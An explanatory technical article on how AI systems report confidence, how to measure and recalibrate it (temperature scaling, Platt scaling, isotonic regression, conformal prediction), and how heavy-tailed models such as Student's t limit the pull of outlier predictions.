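# Calibrating confidence reports from AI systems and limiting the influence of outlier predictions

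## What a confidence report is, and what makes a prediction an outlier

A confidence report is an AI system's stated estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right, or how far off it may be. Examples include a chatbot adding "80% sure" to a trivia answer and a vision network attaching an error of two pixels to the location of a runway corner in an image. Anyone who combines several predictions needs these reports to decide how much each prediction should count. This can go wrong in three ways. The stated confidence may not match how often the system is right. One badly wrong prediction with high confidence may pull the combined answer away from the truth. Several predictions may also rest on the same mistake, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

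Suppose an AI system estimates the length of a machine part five times from photographs and returns 10.1, 9.8, 10.3, 9.9 and 25 centimetres. With each estimate it reports a standard deviation of 0.5, which measures the typical size of the error. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 68% of them are smaller than one standard deviation and 95% are smaller than two. The average of the five estimates is 13.02, which is not close to any of them. If the reported standard deviations are accurate and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of that average is 0.5/√5, or 0.22. The resulting 95% interval runs from 12.6 to 13.5 and contains none of the five estimates.

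### Where the reports come from

Confidence reports take two forms. If an answer is either right or wrong, the report is the probability that it is right. If the answer is a quantity, the report is an estimate with a spread (10.1, give or take 0.5) or an interval (9.1 to 11.1, with 95% confidence).

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product over its $T$ tokens:

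$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which tends to shrink as the answer gets longer, so researchers often use $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ instead, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a length-adjusted score of 0.71. Both scores reflect how likely the model is to produce that exact wording, which can differ from the probability that the answer is true. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali", which split the probability between them even though they mean the same thing.

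Token scores also depend heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answers fixed and changed only that text, across 20 pairings of five open models with four question sets. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. On average, the token score was worse than the model's stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones after the bare question, but better after the original prompt.

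Stated confidence is the easiest kind to get, since one only has to ask, but it can be uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models, of 3 to 9 billion parameters, that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A hybrid method also uses the probabilities the model assigns to the numbers it could state. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the model's probability for each possible first decimal digit of its confidence and computes a weighted average. A model that puts 0.6 on "0.8-something" and 0.4 on "0.9-something" gets 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89.

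A third source is agreement, measured by running the system several times and counting how often it gives the same answer. Four of the five lengths above are close to 10, so agreement is 80%. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that a system can consistently give the same wrong answer.

When a prediction is a quantity, engineers can train a network to output a variance (the square of the standard deviation) with each estimate. They can also train several networks and measure how much their estimates differ. The predicted variance mostly reflects noise in the data, such as a blurred image, while differences between networks tend to reflect a lack of knowledge that more training data might fix.

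### Calibration, sharpness and ranking

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration can only be judged over many predictions, not from a single answer. Sharpness is how narrow or decisive the reports are, whether or not they are correct. Ranking ability is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

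Picture three systems that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. (The last two columns hold penalties explained below; lower is better.)

| System | Confidence reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| B | 95% on the 70 right answers, 85% on the 30 wrong ones | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.219 | 0.605 |
| C | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.150 | 0.464 |

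System A is perfectly calibrated, but its reports carry no information about individual answers, so they don't help in deciding which answers to check. System B gives every correct answer a higher confidence than every wrong one, but it gives 85% to answers that are all wrong. Recalibration, a correction fitted on cases with known answers, could fix B completely but could not help A. System C is calibrated and sharper than A.

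The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving each bin $B_m$ a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For B this is 0.7 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.29. If all of B's answers go into one bin, the same formula gives 0.22, because the average confidence is 0.92 and the accuracy is 0.70. The choice of bins can therefore change the result, although in Kim and Kang's data, switching to other ways of estimating ECE changed the gap between stated and token confidence by only 0.005 to 0.027. ECE also has a worse defect, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out. A system can push its ECE towards zero by reporting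 its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, as A does.

Forecasts of quantities can also be similarly calibrated but differ in sharpness. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 forecasts of a quantity whose average shifted from one occasion to the next. One forecaster knew the current average. Another knew only the long-run spread of outcomes and issued the same forecast every time. Their 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% and 90.7% of the time, so coverage alone barely distinguished them. But the first forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide and the second's were 4.65. The paper recommends looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

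### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the reported probability $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

The log score is the average of $-\ln \hat p_i$ for right answers and $-\ln(1-\hat p_i)$ for wrong ones. For a forecast of a quantity, it is $-\ln f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the forecast density at the actual value $x$.

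Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what she believes. For the Brier score, if she believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$, her expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which equals $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$. Her report changes just the second term, which is zero only when $p = q$.

Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. One is the absolute gap, $|p-y|$. A forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ expects a penalty of $q + p(1-2q)$, which is linear in $p$, so a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that the matching rule for quantities, which scores a forecast by the density it gives to the outcome, also favours exaggeration.

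Proper rules can rank two flawed systems differently. In the table, A does better than B on the Brier score but worse on the log score. The rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If the part is really 10 centimetres long, the estimate of 10.1 gets a log score of 0.25, and the estimate of 25 gets 450. Gneiting and colleagues say that the log score lacks robustness, and offer the continuous ranked probability score as a more robust alternative. For large errors, this score grows roughly linearly with the distance between the estimate and the true length, and for the estimate of 25 it is about 14.7.

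### Likelihood and updating

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. It starts with a prior, a weight for each possible value of the unknown quantity before any outputs arrive. One multiplies each weight by the likelihood, the probability that a model of the errors gives to the observed outputs if that value were the true one. Rescaling the weights to add up to one gives the posterior, the revised belief. For a true length $\theta$ and outputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with independent errors:

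$$p(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta)$$

Suppose the length is either 10 or 11 cm, and errors are normal with the reported standard deviation of 0.5. The first output, 10.1, is about five times as probable if the length is 10. After four outputs, the evidence favours 10 by about 2,000 to 1. The next output, 25, fits both lengths badly, but it is 14 away from 11 and 15 away from 10. In the far tail of a normal curve, that one-centimetre difference favours 11 by a factor of $e^{58}$, or roughly $10^{25}$, which overwhelms the evidence from the four sensible outputs.

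With a flat prior, this calculation again gives the average of 13.02. If the reported spreads differ, the same assumptions give a weighted average, with each estimate's weight proportional to one over its variance. The problem is the normal curve, which treats an error of thirty standard deviations as practically impossible. Heavy-tailed likelihoods such as Student's t allow for large errors.

### What makes a prediction an outlier

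NIST's *What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, defines an outlier as an observation an abnormal distance from the others, and notes that the analyst must decide what is abnormal. Hawkins (1980) defines it as a value so far from the rest that one suspects a different mechanism produced it.

A confidence report provides a scale for judging a prediction's error, which bare data lack. In this setting, an outlier is a prediction much further from the truth than its reported uncertainty allows. The natural measure is the error in units of the reported standard deviation, $z = (x-\theta)/\sigma$. If the true length is 10 and the reported standard deviation is 0.5, the estimate of 10.3 has $z = 0.6$ and the estimate of 25 has $z = 30$. A large error distorts the combined estimate when its reported spread is small. If the system had reported a standard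 deviation of 10 for its estimate of 25, $z$ would be 1.5 and the estimate would not be an outlier. Inverse-variance weighting would then give that run 1/400 of the weight of each of the others, and the combined estimate would be 10.03.

The truth is usually unknown at the time, so in practice people measure a prediction's distance from the other predictions, which can fail when there are few of them. The NIST page gives a common rule that flags any value more than one and a half times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) above the upper quartile. For the five lengths, the limit is 29.35, so the rule doesn't flag the 25, because the 25 itself widens the interquartile range. The 25 does stand out against the reported spread, since it lies about thirty standard deviations from the median.

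Ordinary noise also produces extreme values. According to Spectroscopy (2018), a trade magazine, a set of 20 normally distributed readings has at least one more than two standard deviations from the mean almost two-thirds of the time. Discarding these readings makes the remaining data look more precise than they are.

Steady bias is a different fault and can be harder to see. If every run's result is 0.6 too high, each is only 1.2 reported standard deviations off, so none stands out. Averaging 100 runs makes the problem worse because it shrinks the calculated standard deviation to 0.05 but leaves the error at 0.6, twelve times as large.

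A surprising prediction may also be correct. If four runs measured the wrong part and the fifth found the right one, then 25 is the good estimate and the other four are the outliers. *Standard Practice for Dealing With Outlying Observations*, from the industrial standards body ASTM, recommends investigating the cause when a stray value may come from a procedural or recording error, and allows that the value may be kept afterward. We can't tell from the five numbers alone which estimate is right. The four runs are strong evidence for 10 only if each could have gone wrong independently of the others.

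### Errors that outputs share

Two outputs share an error when one cause pushes both off in the same direction, so if one is wrong, the other is more likely to be wrong too. For example, blur in a photograph can cause a shared error across four runs on it. A constant correction would remove a steady bias, but it can't remove this shared error, which may be upward on one photograph and downward on the next. When outputs share errors, the effective number of outputs, meaning how many independent ones would give the same information, can be far below the number of runs.

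Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, simulated this for a system that works out an aircraft's position from the four corners of a runway. They made the errors at the corners rise and fall together, then ran the calculation as if the errors were independent. The position estimates were sharper and overconfident. Errors can also persist over time, so when the team used real sensor data from one landing approach, they kept measurements at least a second apart to weaken the link between successive errors.

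### Where the evidence comes from

Developers publish little on any of this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any. Most of the evidence therefore comes from separate studies. In simulations of tracking systems, researchers can plant outliers and compare every estimate with a known truth, but only for the kinds of error they thought to plant. Controlled tests of language models score stated confidence on questions with agreed answers, which leaves out most open-ended writing. Studies of repeated answers and of panels of different models measure how often outputs fail together. Studies of conversations and agent runs are closer to everyday use, but each output depends on earlier ones, which makes causes harder to isolate. Tests in navigation and robotics compare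 predicted spreads with measured positions, but only for particular sensors and places.

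## The mathematics of correcting reported confidence

If a system has answered with 90% confidence a thousand times and was right 700 times, its next report of 90% should be read as about 70%. Recalibration methods turn such a record into a rule for correcting new reports. They all need a calibration set, a collection of cases with known answers that the model did not train on, because models tend to be overconfident about their training data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how this happens in classifiers. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, more training can still lower the log score by raising its confidence.

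| Method | What one fits | How one fits it | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number, the temperature | Lowest log score on the calibration set | The system's top answer never changes |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers, a slope and an offset | Lowest log score on the calibration set | Reports keep their order if the slope is positive |
| Isotonic regression | A step function that never falls | Lowest Brier score on the calibration set | No two reports swap places |
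| Variance rescaling | One factor for all standard deviations | Lowest log score, assuming normal errors | The average squared standardised error on the calibration set is 1 |
| Split conformal prediction | One cut-off | A quantile of the errors on the calibration set | New intervals contain the truth at least as often as promised, on average, if the cases are exchangeable |

Only split conformal prediction guarantees, from a limited number of calibration cases, how often new reports will be right.

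### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a score called a logit, $z_k$, for each possible answer $k$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities $\pi_k$ by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same positive number $T$:

$$p_T(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{\pi_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j \pi_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards each other, and a temperature below 1 pushes them apart. The right-hand form needs only the probabilities, so the method also works without access to the logits, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

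For a single report $p$ that an answer is right, the logit is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For the system that says 90% and is right 70% of the time, the logit of 0.9 is 2.197 and the logit of 0.7 is 0.847, so the temperature is 2.197/0.847, or about 2.6. The same temperature is then applied to every other report. A report of 60% has a logit of 0.405, which becomes 0.156 after division, or 54%. A report of 99% becomes 85%, and 50% stays at 50%. Only the 90% reports determined the temperature in this example, so the other corrections follow from the shape of the formula and could be wrong.

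Real calibration sets contain many levels of confidence, so one chooses the temperature that gives the lowest average log score. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is exactly one such temperature as long as the model gets at least one calibration case wrong. If the model gets them all right, the best temperature is zero, which turns every report into 100%. This can easily happen with a small set, since a model that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, so the correction can never raise confidence.

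According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox used the parameter now called temperature to test whether probabilities were calibrated in a 1958 paper. A best-fitting temperature of 1 means that the probabilities need no correction of this kind, and a higher one means, in Cox's words, that they "vary too much".

The method works surprisingly well on image classifiers, given that it adjusts only one number. Guo and colleagues tested it on a 110-layer network using CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), Hao, Lu and colleagues fitted a temperature for a strong image model on half of the ImageNet validation images, and ECE on the other half fell from 26.2% to 3.0%.

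### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A temperature can't move a report from one side of 50% to the other. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time when it says 90%, and 40% of the time when it says 60%, with equally many cases of each. The best single temperature is about 3.0, which gives 68% and 53%, so the lower report is still 13 points too high. Platt scaling adds an offset:

$$\hat q = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

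With $a = 0.70$ and $b = -0.69$ it gives 70% and 40%, as it should. A report of 75% becomes 52%.

Hao and colleagues applied Platt scaling to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answering MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They used the average logit of the answer's tokens in place of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. ECE on held-out questions fell by about half, from 18.3% to 9.0%. The remaining error suggests that a curve with two parameters didn't fit this model's mistakes very well.

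Using more parameters can make calibration worse. Matrix scaling multiplies the list of logits by a matrix and adds an offset to each, which requires fitting 10,100 parameters for 100 categories. On the CIFAR-100 network above, Guo and colleagues found that it raised ECE from 16.5% to 25.5% because it fitted noise in the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro report that later researchers made it competitive by penalising extreme parameter values. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the top answer, so more flexible linear methods could also reduce accuracy.

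Isotonic regression uses a step function instead of a smooth curve. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes it as finding the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error, and therefore the lowest Brier score. The method sorts cases by confidence and merges neighbouring groups whenever the more confident group has the lower accuracy. Suppose a system reports 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on 100 answers each, and gets 50, 65, 55 and 75 of them right. The 80% group is less accurate than the 70% group, so the two merge and both get their combined accuracy, 60%. The corrected reports are 50%, 60%, 60% and 75%.

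This freedom helps when the errors follow an unusual pattern. System B in the earlier table reported 95% confidence in answers that were all right and 85% in answers that were all wrong. Isotonic regression changes these reports to 100% and 0%, which no temperature could do. But a single exception to a report of exactly 0% or 100% makes the log score infinite. Isotonic regression also needs more data than temperature scaling. On the CIFAR-100 network, it reduced ECE to 5.0%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%.

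### Rescaling a reported spread

When the prediction is a quantity, the simplest correction multiplies every reported standard deviation by one factor, $s$. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, derive it from the log score of a normal curve. For $m$ calibration cases with standardised errors $z_i = (x_i - \theta_i)/\sigma_i$, one minimises

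$$m \ln s + \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i^2$$

The first term penalises wide intervals and the second penalises errors that are large for their interval. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i^2}$$

If four standardised errors are 0.5, −1.5, 2 and −1, their mean square is 1.875 and $s$ is 1.37. A reported standard deviation of 0.5 becomes 0.68.

Laves and colleagues found that image networks systematically reported spreads that were too small. A network learns its spread from its errors on training images, which are smaller than its errors on new images. Laves and colleagues compared the single factor with a small neural network trained to make the same correction, and the small network tended to overfit the calibration set. They also note that a corrector with enough capacity can always make reports look calibrated, even if the original spreads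 are unrelated to the real errors.

The quantity under the square root is also a standard test of reported variances. Tracking and navigation engineers call it the average normalised estimation error squared, or ANEES. For one quantity it should be close to 1. If the system estimates $d$ quantities, such as the three coordinates of an aircraft, the normalised squared error for each case is $e^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} e$, where $e$ is the list of errors and $\hat\Sigma$ is the reported covariance matrix. This averages $d$ if the reports are accurate, so dividing by $d$ keeps the target at 1. Even with correct variances, ANEES computed from 100 independent normal errors varies by chance, falling between 0.74 and 1.30 about 95% of the time.

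ANEES treats overconfidence and underconfidence differently. A system that reports half the true variance scores 2, which is 1 above the target, while one that reports twice the true variance scores 0.5, which is only 0.5 below it. *Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch* (Yan, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) discusses the noncredibility index, which averages logarithms instead and gives about +3 and −3 in these two cases.

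Neither measure distinguishes a steady bias from overconfidence. If every estimate of a part's length has a bias of 0.6 cm and an accurately reported standard deviation of 0.5 cm, ANEES is 1 + (0.6/0.5)², or 2.44. Variance rescaling would then widen every interval by 56%, although the right correction is to subtract 0.6 cm. Yan and colleagues therefore first check whether the standardised errors are symmetric around zero and, if not, subtract the average error before judging the spread.

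### How one outlier spoils the fit

Squaring gives large errors a disproportionate influence. Suppose 99 standardised errors have a mean square of 1, so the reports are accurate, and one error equals 20. The mean square of all 100 is (99 + 400)/100, or 4.99, and the fitted factor is its square root, 2.23. One case has made every interval more than twice as wide, yet its own estimate is still about nine corrected standard deviations from the truth. If these estimates are then combined with another system's by inverse-variance weighting, each of the 99 good ones gets about a fifth of the weight it should.

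A robust fit uses the median instead. For normal errors, half of the standardised errors are smaller than 0.674 in absolute value, so the factor is the observed median absolute value divided by 0.674. Adding one outlier to 99 normal errors changes that factor from 1 to about 1.01, whether the outlier is 20 or 2,000.

Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, found the same problem in real data. He examined 33 sets of machine-learning predictions about materials, whose developers had already recalibrated the reported uncertainties. In one set of 5,905 predictions, five outlying errors raised the ANEES to about 820. Refitting a single scaling factor to those data would make every interval about 29 times as wide. A standard significance test did not reject the set as miscalibrated, because the outliers had also made the test's margin of error very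 large.

Pernot's simulations show that the test can also reject predictions that are calibrated. He generated calibrated sets of 5,000 predictions with errors drawn from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. At 2.1 degrees of freedom, a test that should have accepted 95% of these sets accepted only 65%. The test became unreliable below about six degrees of freedom. More data would not help much, since 5,000 predictions is already a large set.

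If one in a hundred future predictions also misses by 20 standard deviations, the outlier was representative, and the median's factor of 1.01 does not account for those misses. The larger factor describes the variance correctly but the ordinary cases badly, and no single factor can describe both under a normal curve. Pernot thinks the most promising solution is to report intervals instead of standard deviations, which means working with quantiles.

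### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction builds intervals, or sets of answers, directly from the sizes of past errors. One first chooses a score that is large when a prediction is bad. For the part lengths this could be the absolute standardised error, $|x-\theta|/\sigma$. The method then has three steps:

1. Compute the scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ of the $n$ calibration cases.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
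3. For a new case, include every possible value whose score would be at most $\hat q$. Here this gives the interval from $x - \hat q\sigma$ to $x + \hat q\sigma$.

The guarantee is that

$$P(\text{the new interval contains the truth}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The coverage guarantee requires exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a version of the proof. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$ scores. The chance that it is among the $k$ smallest is therefore $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. If no two scores are equal, coverage is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, so the intervals are not needlessly conservative on average.

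The argument holds even if the model is poor or its errors don't follow a normal curve. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) points out that the training data may even come from a different source than the calibration data. However, a finite interval requires a minimum number of calibration cases. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and fewer than 19 cases, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the interval has to be infinitely wide.

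For the same 100 standardised errors, including the outlier, $k$ is 96 for 95% intervals, and the 96th smallest score is typically about 2.05. A normal curve with accurate reports would give 1.96, so the intervals are about 5% too wide, whereas variance rescaling made them 123% too wide. The size of the outlier again doesn't matter, but this method tolerates fewer outliers than the median does. With five outliers among the 100 cases, the 96th smallest score is itself an outlier, and the intervals become very wide. The guarantee makes this unavoidable, because a 95% interval can't leave out errors that happen 5% of the time or more. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far the remaining errors fall outside the intervals.

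The promised coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so coverage with one particular set may be higher or lower. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that this variation depends only on $\alpha$ and $n$. If there are no ties, long-run coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. For 95% intervals, its standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and 0.7 with 1,000.

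The same steps work for language models. On a multiple-choice question, the score can be one minus the probability of the correct option. If $\hat q$ is 0.85, the answer set contains every option with a probability of at least 15%. Longer texts need a different score. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, split each text into factual claims and give each claim an uncertainty score. For every calibration text, they find how high the uncertainty cut-off can go before a false claim is kept. A conformal quantile of these values gives the cut-off for new texts. They remove the claims above it, and with probability at least $1-\alpha$ all the remaining claims are true. "True" here means that the claim would pass the check used in calibration, which GPT-4o performed in their experiments.

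One can also use coverage to test confidence reports without correcting them. Valentin and colleagues counted how often an aircraft's true position fell inside the predicted region at every confidence level. The 90% region, for example, should contain the true position 90% of the time. An outlier counts as one miss in such a test, however far away it is. They also found that good coverage for each coordinate doesn't imply good coverage for the full position. After a Kalman filter (a standard algorithm for updating an estimate as measurements arrive) had combined the position estimates from one landing approach, each of the three coordinates was still calibrated separately, but the full position was not.

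### Correct on average, wrong for individual cases

Suppose a system reports 80% confidence on every question. Half of the questions are arithmetic and half are about dates, and it gets 95% of the arithmetic questions and 65% of the date questions right. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is 15 points too low on arithmetic and 15 points too high on dates. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't correct this because their only input is the reported confidence, which is the same for both kinds of question.

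The conformal guarantee has the same limitation. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes marginal coverage, which holds on average over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which would hold for each input, and argues that users need to measure the gap. Intervals with 90% coverage overall may cover 98% of easy cases and 82% of hard ones. Rubashevskii and colleagues found this kind of gap when they set a single cut-off for the Mistral 7B model's texts about inventions and landmarks. The combined coverage was on target, but coverage was too high for inventions and too low for landmarks.

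One response is to calibrate each group separately. If the cases within each group are exchangeable, the conformal guarantee then holds for every group. This requires knowing which group a new case belongs to and having enough calibration cases in each group. Splitting 1,000 cases into ten equal groups raises the standard deviation of coverage from 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points, as computed above. People may also disagree about which groups matter, and coverage can still be lower for a subgroup within a group.

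Rubashevskii and colleagues propose adjusting the cut-off to the prompt. They split the calibration data into two parts and train a small network on one part to predict the relevant quantile of the score from a numerical summary of the prompt. They then divide every score by its predicted quantile, so that scores from easy and hard prompts become comparable, and use the other part to find one conformal cut-off for these ratios. The overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts poorly, because the final cut-off comes from cases the network did not train on. In their experiment with inventions and landmarks, coverage for both categories moved close to the target.

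Dividing an error by the reported standard deviation, as in the part-length example, is a simple version of the same idea. Mattei and Loureiro list several counterparts for probabilities, in which a neural network chooses a different temperature for each input. All of these depend on how well the extra model predicts difficulty, and they can overfit.

None of these methods guarantees the right coverage for every individual input. When inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input recurs, a method that assumes nothing about the data can guarantee this only with intervals that are infinitely wide on average. So I think the practical choice is between a strong guarantee of coverage for a few groups and a weaker expectation of it for many.

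### Why a correction can't improve the ranking

AUROC measures how often right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, so it depends only on the order of the reports. Platt scaling with a positive slope applies the same increasing function to every report, so a wrong answer that had higher confidence than a right one still does. Isotonic regression can give the two answers equal confidence, but it can't reverse their order. Someone who has time to check only the 50 least confident answers will check the same 50 after Platt scaling as before it.

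Temperature scaling has the same property when there are two options. With more than two, it never reorders the options within a question, but it can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of two options on one question, and on another gives 52% to one option and 16% to each of three others. A temperature of 2.6 leaves the 50% unchanged but lowers the 52% to 34%. Fitting the temperature doesn't optimize the ranking, so such changes may improve or worsen it.

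The quality of the ranking also determines how useful conformal sets are. In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) stress that coverage holds for any score, but that the sets are small only if the score ranks true answers above false ones. With a useless score, the sets still reach 90% coverage, but only by including nearly every candidate. Improving the ranking requires information that the original report lacks. Zeng and colleagues get it by rephrasing the prompt or varying the model slightly, and then favouring candidates that rank near the top consistently over those that do so only once. When this variation was informative, their sets were smaller at the same coverage.

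### When the cases change

A correction is fitted to one set of cases and can be wrong for others. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2.6 turns a report of 90% into 70%. If the system moves to easier questions and is right 90% of the time when it says 90%, the correction makes an accurate report 20 points too low. If it moves to harder questions and is right only half the time when it says 90%, the corrected report is still 20 points too high. Neither change can be detected from the calibration set.

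Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the calibration and test cases come from the same distribution. Hao and colleagues likewise expect their corrections to hold for new data of the same kind. Conformal prediction needs exchangeability. When that condition fails, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves only a weaker bound, $1-\alpha-\eta$, where $\eta$ is an extra allowance for missed coverage.

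Mattei and Loureiro note that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, and that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both disturb that calibration. A temperature fitted to one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, even on the same questions.

Calibrating each group separately protects against changes in how often each group comes up. If a system starts getting more questions about landmarks and fewer about inventions, a shared cut-off loses its guarantee, but separate cut-offs keep theirs as long as the questions within each category stay the same. If the landmark questions get harder, only new cases with known answers can show how far off the old correction is.

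## The mathematics of limiting the pull of a wrong prediction

Recalibration applies the same rule to every report, so it doesn't correct individual blunders. Multiplying all five standard deviations in the part-length example by the same factor leaves the estimate of 25 centimetres with the same weight in the average as each of the other four. Limiting its pull requires a different assumption about how large errors can be.

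### Why a normal curve sets no limit

Under normal (Gaussian) errors, the logarithm of the likelihood for a true length $\theta$ is a constant minus half the sum of the squared standardised errors. The most likely length is the one at which its slope is zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{x_i-\theta}{\sigma_i^2} = 0$$

Each term is the pull of one estimate, and it grows in proportion to the distance, without limit. In the example, each extra centimetre in the stray estimate raises the average by a fifth of a centimetre. If the system had returned 250 cm instead of 25 cm, the average would be 58.02 cm.

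Misplaced confidence makes this worse, because an estimate's pull is divided by its reported variance. If the system had reported a standard deviation of 0.05 for its estimate of 25, that estimate would count 100 times as much as each of the others, and the combined estimate would be 24.42. Gagnon and Desgagné (2026), in *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers*, trace the problem to the tails of the normal curve. An estimate of 25 is almost impossible if the length is near 10, and the other four estimates are almost impossible if it is near 25, so the calculation gives a value in between that none of the data support.

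Tempering raises a likelihood to a power below one so that it counts for less. It doesn't help if every estimate gets the same power, because halving all five pulls leaves the balance point at 13.02 and only widens the interval around it.

### The weight that Student's t gives

Student's t distribution looks like a normal curve in the middle but falls off much more slowly. For a standardised error $r = (x-\theta)/\sigma$, its density is proportional to

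$$\left(1+\frac{r^2}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$$

Here $\nu$ is the number of degrees of freedom. As it grows, the tails get lighter and the curve approaches the normal distribution. At $r = 30$, the normal density is about $10^{-196}$, while the t density with $\nu = 4$ is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. An error of that size is still rare under the t distribution, but it no longer outweighs all the other data.

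To find the pull, take the negative logarithm, which is $\frac{\nu+1}{2}\ln(1+r^2/\nu)$ plus a constant, and differentiate with respect to $r$. The result is

$$\frac{(\nu+1)\,r}{\nu+r^2} = w(r)\,r, \qquad w(r)=\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+r^2}$$

The same step for a normal curve gives $r$. Student's t therefore multiplies that pull by a weight $w(r)$ that shrinks as the error grows. With $\nu = 4$, the weight is 1.25 for an error of zero, 1 for one scale unit, 0.38 for three and 0.0055 for thirty.

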